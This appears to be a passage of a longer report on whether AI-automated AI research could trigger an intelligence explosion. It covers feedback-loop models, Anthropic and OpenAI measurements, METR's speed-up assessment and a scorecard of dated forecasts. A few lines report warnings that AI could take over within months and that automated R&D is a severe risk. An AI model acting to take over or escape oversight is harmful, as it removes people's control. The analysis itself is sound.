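Long training runs are the clearest example of work that has to happen in sequence. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. This works only if each gain is large enough to divide, and the part used to shorten training can't also improve the model.

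### The loops through chips and revenue

All these models keep the stock of chips fixed, which makes an explosion harder. AI could also help design better chips and build more of them. Software improvement is the fastest of these three loops, but it is also the least likely to sustain acceleration alone. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip technology alone and about 80% for producing more chips. These figures are judgements, but the order makes sense because good ideas get harder to find, whereas a second chip factory needn't be much harder to build than the first.

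Feedback loops that would each die out alone can sustain progress together. Suppose AI does all the research on software and chips, and the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. If r is 0.6 in each field, a doubling of research effort brings 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of chip performance. The number of researchers then doubles 1.2 times, which is enough for progress to accelerate.

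*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026, National Bureau of Economic Research Working Paper 35155) extends this idea to a network of industries. Its model has a technological loop, in which research in one industry can make research in others more productive, as better chips do for software, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together outweigh the drag from diminishing returns.

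In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, output reaches infinity within six years if AI does all the software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. It is less surprising that 5% is enough if software is already close to the threshold for explosive growth, as several estimates of r suggest, because even weak feedback from other sectors could then push the whole system past it.

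The six-year figure assumes fully automated software research, so it doesn't give a calendar date. Tasks that AI cannot do could also prevent the explosion unless automation spreads quickly, and nobody knows how quickly it will. Trammell's objection also applies. He finds that none of the models economists and AI forecasters have used so far includes a limit on parallel work. Such a limit could matter more here than in the software models, because this loop also includes factories and power stations.

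## What AI companies have measured about their own research

The models of software improvement depend on how much more research AI companies get done when their AI improves, a figure only the companies can supply. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published several relevant measurements. Most count work, such as lines of code or the hours that AI agents spend on tasks (an agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, running programs and checking the results). But the feedback loop depends on whether that extra work produces a better next model sooner.

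### From eight times the code to less than twice the speed

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to its programs as in 2024. The amount had been flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Anthropic's AI system Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code. Anthropic warned that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

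Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the real gain. His simplest model is:

gain in a researcher's output = (gain in code)^(share of time spent coding)

If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI speeds up only their coding, then producing eight times as much code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive overall. This result hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other research work. If it replaces other work poorly, researchers will have shifted time away from coding, and AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive to yield eight times the code. If it replaces other work well, they will have spent most of their time coding, and a speed-up of about five would be enough. In both cases, researchers become between 2.7 and 3 times as productive overall.

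The code is the weaker part of the estimate, because programmers using AI tend to write more lines for the same task. In an earlier METR experiment, the increase was somewhere between 1.2-fold and 2.6-fold. Kwa corrects for this with a value from the middle of that range and assumes that AI helps less with the most important code, which reduces the gain to about twofold. People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them. Overall, Kwa estimates that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

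Research also needs computing power, which coding agents don't supply. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research rises with labour to the power 0.55. If researchers are 2.8 times as productive, research as a whole is about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling its speed would require them to be about 3.5 times as productive. These estimates are consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that the speedup from AI was "well short of" a lasting doubling in the pace of progress.

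### What researchers believe about their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced the following month. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic found this estimate plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had shown that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

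In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with sixteen experienced programmers. They listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers took about 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown is out of date, since the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's and many of the programmers had little experience with them. But the trial is still a reason to distrust surveys, because the programmers believed the tools had sped up work they had just finished, when the tools had slowed it down.

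Kwa reports that METR could not run another randomised trial in 2026 because programmers had come to rely on AI so much that they were reluctant to work without it. The people who expect the largest gains from AI are the most likely to refuse to take part, so a trial of those who remain would tend to understate its effect. METR instead published a survey in May, in which technical workers estimated their gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

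METR (2026) also criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to state its view of the speed-up more precisely and suggests that an outside group run the surveys.

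Even an accurate answer would describe one person's work, not the company's progress. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments, doing their own work four times as fast makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast. Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

### Tests with a fixed goal

Measuring AI on a fixed task avoids some of these problems. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing every correctness check. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast on average. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

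Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends heavily on how much the original program could be improved, so real training runs have not become 52 times as fast. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, because they all had the same task.

A company also can't keep making gains of this kind forever. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress on one part of AI training may speed up growth only temporarily, because most of the cost soon comes from the parts that AI can't improve.

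Another of Anthropic's tests left more of the research to AI. The problem was whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, which matters for AI safety because people may someday have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The goal was to close the gap between the stronger model's performance when supervised only by the weaker model and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent about a week and closed 23% of the gap, while a group of Claude agents closed 97%.

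The agents devised their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared their findings. They worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a normal week, and the computing cost about $18,000. The method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and a problem with a clear score is much easier to hand over to agents than deciding what to study next.

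Anthropic tried to measure that kind of judgement too. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the best model's suggestion as better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

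Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had gone wrong, so these percentages don't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An assistant that corrects some mistakes could still be very useful if researchers can tell when to follow its suggestions.

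### Agent hours and success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how much the company's researchers use agents. Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

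These are inputs to research. An hour of agent time counts the same whether the agent finds an important bug or keeps repeating a failed command, and a larger bill could reflect more valuable agents or more careless use. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. With inputs growing that quickly, output could rise a good deal even if the feedback loop were weak.

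OpenAI's researchers also ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they had far more computing power by then. The company warns that such counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Totals can also change little while the research behind them changes. In August, OpenAI restricted its newest model, Astra, to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training on models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but increased use on other models offset about 85% of that drop.

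Success rates are a more relevant measure. In November, OpenAI published a second post under the same main title, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. It estimated that, among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The median researcher's use of AI had reached $2,400 a day. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest users' daily use at up to $23,000.

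Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, agents would finish both without help about a fifth of the time. Longer tasks also needed more supervision. According to the September post, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Only a tiny part of the agents' output was high-level planning.

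A rising success rate is also hard to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. They may assign harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress, or they may learn which tasks agents do well and assign more of those, which would exaggerate it.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's figures with forecasts of task length based on METR's time horizon. At a success rate of 80%, the forecasts imply tasks 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI's agents complete in practice. For Google's agents the ratio is 41. The forecasts are extrapolated from test tasks, which are much tidier than real research, so the comparison shows that test results exaggerate how much real work agents can take over. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can handle was still growing between June and October, though much more slowly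 than the forecasts implied.

### Whether the models improved faster

If the extra activity strengthens the loop, models should improve faster than before. The usual measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason step by step, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training.

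Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests, according to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of every test and the ability of every AI model together, so Anthropic can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with those in the public index.

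The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Output at Anthropic has therefore accelerated, but by much less than activity has.

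METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods of analysis, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests two possible reasons for that lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added recent models that Anthropic uses only internally. Mowshowitz finds the acceleration unsurprising, but notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

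*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

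Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The evidence METR could publish is mainly about well-specified tasks, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

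In a post on the forum LessWrong after METR's report appeared, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered an alternative explanation, that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI did. On the public index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models sped up similarly about a year later. If coding agents had caused a second doubling across the industry, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but nostalgebraist finds only one doubling at each company.

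This explanation fits the timing well, and METR's view of late 2025 is compatible with it. It can't easily explain any further acceleration in 2026, because adopting a new training method should raise the rate of improvement once, whereas help from AI should keep raising it as models improve. The public scores are too sparse to show which has happened. OpenAI's scores suggest a roughly constant rate of improvement since 2024, even though its use of agents has risen sharply this year.

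AI also seems to have contributed little to one of the largest recent advances. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who had worked with an earlier, less capable generation of models. METR's figure of 80% refers to the situation months later, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement.

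Anthropic's public and private accounts differ slightly in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said in a public report in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

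### How strong the loop would have to be

A warning threshold based on speed is different from the returns threshold, above which progress accelerates with no growth in outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how far AI research is from the second one. Three factors multiplied together must exceed 1:

return on research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

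The first factor is r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Research effort now includes chips as well as people. Efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1. They assume that efficiency triples every year, which matches the roughly threefold annual growth in both companies' staff and their computing power for experiments.

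For the third factor, they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency improves a model as much as doubling its training compute. In Epoch AI's data, a model's score rises by about 4.5 ECI points each time training compute doubles (about 6.5 points for each factor of e, or 2.7). At that rate, tripling efficiency every year adds about 7 points a year. This is half of the 14 points a year that the best models have gained, which seems reasonable because computing power was also growing quickly.

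Nobody has measured the second factor, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Doubling algorithmic efficiency makes models 4.5 points better. With the first factor at 1, doubling efficiency again takes twice the research effort, so those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

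They then compared this with recent experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has added about 9% to their productivity. Sixteen points correspond to about 3.6 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, while a fourfold gain in research productivity is two doublings. The product of the three factors is therefore about 0.56. For it to reach 1, AI would have had to make research nearly twelve times as productive.

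Even 9% is probably too high. The fourfold gain is self-reported and refers to what people produce, but research also depends on computing power. The return is about 6% per point using Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for researchers, and less than 4% using the figure of 1.8 for research as a whole. The comparison also mixes models, because the staff were judging Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between two other models.

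The 15% threshold is also uncertain because it depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate. The table recalculates the threshold for each estimate, keeping the growth of research effort at threefold a year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | First factor | Research gain needed per ECI point |
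|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Main training run, small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Main training run, largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Main training run (the value used) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All software improvements | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All software improvements | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, a return of 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But if the rapid growth in spending on agents means that research effort now grows much faster than threefold a year, the first factor is smaller and the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues left this spending out because companies don't publish how much of their research budgets goes to running agents.

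The return per point is probably rising too. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's figures on code suggest the same. Output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

An average return below the threshold over 16 points doesn't rule out that the loop has recently crossed it. Suppose the first 8 points brought no gain in research and the last 8 brought all of the fourfold gain. The average would still be 9% per point, but the recent return would be about 19%, which is above the threshold. This is an extreme case, and it takes the self-reported fourfold gain at face value.

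METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself either, because a loop only half as strong as necessary could produce the same doubling. In the model, a loop with a product of 0.5 would eventually double the speed of progress by itself if staff and chips kept growing at their old rates. Each improvement would lead to another half as large, and together they would add up to twice the original gain.

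Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial to measure directly how much extra AI capability adds to productivity. A company could give some teams its latest model and others the previous one, then compare how much each group's research improved its algorithms. Researchers who would refuse to work without AI might accept a slightly older model. But when the two models differ by only one ECI point, the company would have to distinguish a 9% gain from a 15% gain, even though results vary widely between projects.

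## Dated predictions and how they have scored

Forecasters have predicted dates for longevity escape velocity (LEV) and the intelligence explosion for decades, and several of those dates have passed. In the tables below, a prediction counts as failed if its date passed without the event, and as open if its date is still ahead.

### Longevity: the dates move away, but more slowly than time passes

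In December 2004 Aubrey de Grey wrote for BBC News that all his repair therapies should be working in mice within ten years and might work in people ten years after that. In 2011 he told Reuters there was an even chance of bringing ageing under decisive medical control within about 25 years. In 2021 he gave an even chance of reaching longevity escape velocity by 2036. In a later interview he put the odds of reaching it within 12 to 15 years at better than even, and said that a 40-year-old in the West today will more likely than not avoid dying of old age.

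In 2009 the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected that in about fifteen years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy each year. In 2016 he gave the date as around 2029, and in 2025 as roughly 2032.

| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Years ahead | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Grey | 2004 | Repair therapies work in mice by about 2014 | 10 | Failed |
| De Grey | 2004 | The same therapies may work in people by about 2024 | 20 | Failed |
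| Kurzweil | 2009 | LEV by about 2024 | 15 | Failed |
| De Grey | 2011 | Even chance of controlling ageing by about 2036 | 25 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2016 | LEV around 2029 | 13 | Open |
| De Grey | 2021 | Even chance of LEV by 2036 | 15 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2025 | LEV by about 2032 | 7 | Open |

Both men's predicted dates have drawn closer, but by fewer years than have passed. Kurzweil's went from 15 years away to 7 over 16 years. De Grey's went from 20 years away to 15 over 17 years, and nearly all of the delay was added before 2011. Since then he has stayed close to 2036, as one would hope of a forecaster who is learning from experience.

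De Grey's milestone in mice has fared worse. In 2025 he reported a gain of about four months, a sixth of the two years he wanted. If the full result came tomorrow, the ten years he originally allowed between mice and people would end in late 2036, so his date leaves no room for further delay. He usually made his dates conditional on generous funding, and his foundations received far less than he asked for. The lack of funding is a fair excuse for the missed dates, but it doesn't explain why the later ones should be easier to meet.

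Death rates give no support for a shrinking distance either, since they have shown no clear acceleration towards the pace that LEV requires.

The longest-dated prediction is a bet made in 2000, when the biologist Steven Austad wagered S. Jay Olshansky that somebody already alive would reach 150 by 2150. Each put $150 into an investment fund, and in 2016 they doubled the stake. The original $300 would have to grow by about 10% a year to reach the $500 million they hoped their heirs would collect. The oldest living person is 117 and would turn 150 in 2059, so Austad can't win before then. Even if he wins, that would not establish longevity escape velocity, because one lucky person could reach 150 while everyone's risk of death still rose with age.

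### Early dates for machine intelligence

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Ray Solomonoff calculated in 1985 that if machines came to match the whole computer science community and took over its work, their ability would reach an "infinity point" within years. Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

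| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine probably before 2001 | Failed |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | Infinity a few years after machines match the field | Open, no calendar date |
| Vinge | 1993 | Means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Failed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
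| Kurzweil | 2005 | "Singularity" in 2045 | Open |

One could argue that the means Vinge had in mind did exist by 2023, since today's systems descend directly from that year's models. Kurzweil's dates are the most impressive in the table because he has not changed them. He chose 2029 when most researchers thought it absurd, and it now looks late to many of them. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted for five minutes with both GPT-4.5 and a human picked the AI as the human 73% of the time, but the bet requires two-hour interviews.

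In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a collection going back to 1950. More than a third of the forecasters chose a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' predictions were much like those of amateurs, and predictions that could still come true resembled those that had already failed. De Grey's dates for people (20, 25 and 15 years ahead) and Kurzweil's first date for LEV fall in the same range, which is near enough to interest an audience but too far off for anyone to check soon.

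People who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it, which makes published dates earlier still. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and found that the dates in the statements were earlier, though by less than a decade at the median.

### AI 2027 and its curve

Recent AI forecasts look only a few years ahead, so readers can soon check them. The most detailed, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes month by month how AI takes over coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it. In November 2025 the group added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. These statements are consistent, because a person can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still give less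 than even odds that it happens by then.

The supporting model forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate, here 80%. The horizon started at 15 minutes in 2025, and the first doubling took 4.5 months. The forecasters chose different horizons at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder, a month and a half for Nikola Jurkovic and ten years for Eli Lifland. They also moved the resulting dates earlier to allow for AI speeding up research along the way.

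They gave about 45% weight to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an unlimited number of doublings fits into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. Counting only working hours, it takes about ten doublings to get from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's threshold and about sixteen to reach Lifland's, which is a task 80 times as long. Lifland's threshold comes 28 months after Jurkovic's if the doubling time stays constant, but only about eight months after if it shrinks.

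In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The curve reaches infinity after 45 months whatever the starting point, so even an AI that could only manage nanosecond tasks would become a superhuman coder before 2030. Another reader ran a similar test on the simulation, which mixes both kinds of curve, by starting it at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median moved only to 2035, and the most likely date was still mid-2026.

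A model can break down at the extremes and still be useful for the next few years. Titotal's more damaging point was that the forecasters had picked the 10% without evidence and without allowing for any uncertainty about it. METR's data showed a doubling time of 3.5 months in 2024–25, compared with 7 months since 2019, but that could equally mean that progress had switched to a faster exponential. The forecasters also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. If anything, this weakened their case, because shorter delays make progress look faster than it is, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

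The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. Correcting those mistakes, along with other improvements, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. But they defended the curve and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon must reach infinity at some finite level of ability.

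That argument is sound, but it is only about the measuring scale. It gives no date, and it would hold even if AI contributed nothing to AI research. The AI Futures Project expected the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to rise in a straight line over the same stretch of growth in computing power and algorithms. The infinite time horizon therefore differs from the infinity in hyperbolic growth, which comes from feedback. The project modelled that feedback separately, through assumptions about how much AI would speed up research.

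### Longer dates, then much shorter ones

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on a test of software repairs by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, reached about $20 billion a year, more than the predicted $18 billion. The overall estimate depends on the averaging method. Counting every prediction equally raises it to 75%, and taking the median raises it to 84%. By July, newer data had raised their preferred estimate to about 75%.

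At 65% of the pace, the events the scenario sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. By then, their personal forecasts had also moved later, after they rebuilt the model.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | AI can do all coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
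| April 2026 | AI can do all coding | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | AI can replace all researchers | Even odds before 2029 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | AI can replace all researchers | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The milestones get harder down the table, so comparing only the dates understates the change. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast the arrival of an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In November, the group forecast the arrival of an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers.

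Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their method between those two updates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they conceded that nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, and their dates hardly moved.

The large change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. Unless companies or governments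 deliberately slow down, all of them now expect that AI will be able to replace human researchers in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

The 2027 prediction draws on four estimates. Extrapolating the recent rise in "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, gives July or September 2027, assuming no further acceleration. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating employees' own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulated histories in which AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, gives February 2027.

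These methods rely on much the same evidence from one company, so their agreement means less than it seems to. METR notes that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The 1.7 figure for AI's contribution is also sensitive to the estimate of the total speed-up. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the same 80% share would give only about 1.3. Keeping the few simulated histories that match a surprising result is reasonable if the model is basically right, but such a large surprise is also a sign that the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues investigated why its prediction had missed but reached no firm conclusion.

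Others also shortened their forecasts, by different amounts. The AI researcher Paul Christiano warned in November that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He thought those people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying.

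### Beating the forecast is not crossing the threshold

Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, checked 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated it most, while AI experts did better. AI 2027 was unusual because it predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures.

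Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by December, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. The largest miss was about when AI would solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, for which more than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

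Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen. In March 2025, for example, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, it was writing more than 80% of the code at Anthropic. Forecasters also did well on the wider economy, where most expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

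These misses are related. Todd attributes his mostly to guessing that progress would settle between the faster pace that began in 2024 and the older trend, when in fact the faster pace lasted. Anyone who guessed the same way was bound to be wrong about many benchmarks at once. He also assumed that test scores rise by a steady number of points, when they often rise by a steady proportion, so that going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

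A constant rate of improvement, if it was higher than people assumed, would therefore explain most of these results. Forecasters who expected a steep trend were right, but the scores don't test the threshold, because none of the forecasts was about whether progress would keep accelerating with people, chips and money held fixed. Failed dates don't test it either. Good was wrong about the twentieth century, but that doesn't show whether his loop would sustain itself once machines could do the research. Conversely, the 1960 population formula still looked accurate decades after falling birth rates had begun to break the loop behind it.

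Tom Davidson, who published simulations of a software explosion in 2025, regards METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate by itself (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). He divides this feedback loop into three links. The first, from more capable AI to more research labour, looks much stronger than he had thought, because labour grew quickly while ECI scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress.

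Davidson thinks the second link, from labour to total research effort, has hardly changed. Progress at Anthropic became twice as fast, although training compute did not grow twice as fast. This is evidence against the claim that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips, but not against the possibility that a chip shortage would stop the acceleration at several times today's pace. He thinks the third link, from effort back to capability, is a little stronger than before. He concludes that it "could still go either way", and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project.

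### What researchers and companies expect next

AI researchers also disagree about the prospect of an intelligence explosion. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about computing power. Fifteen researchers distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected having good ideas to be harder to automate.

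These numbers aren't a reliable measure of opinion in the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found some of the 25 by searching for papers on self-improvement and ten through recommendations and personal contacts, so people who had not thought much about the subject were unlikely to be included.

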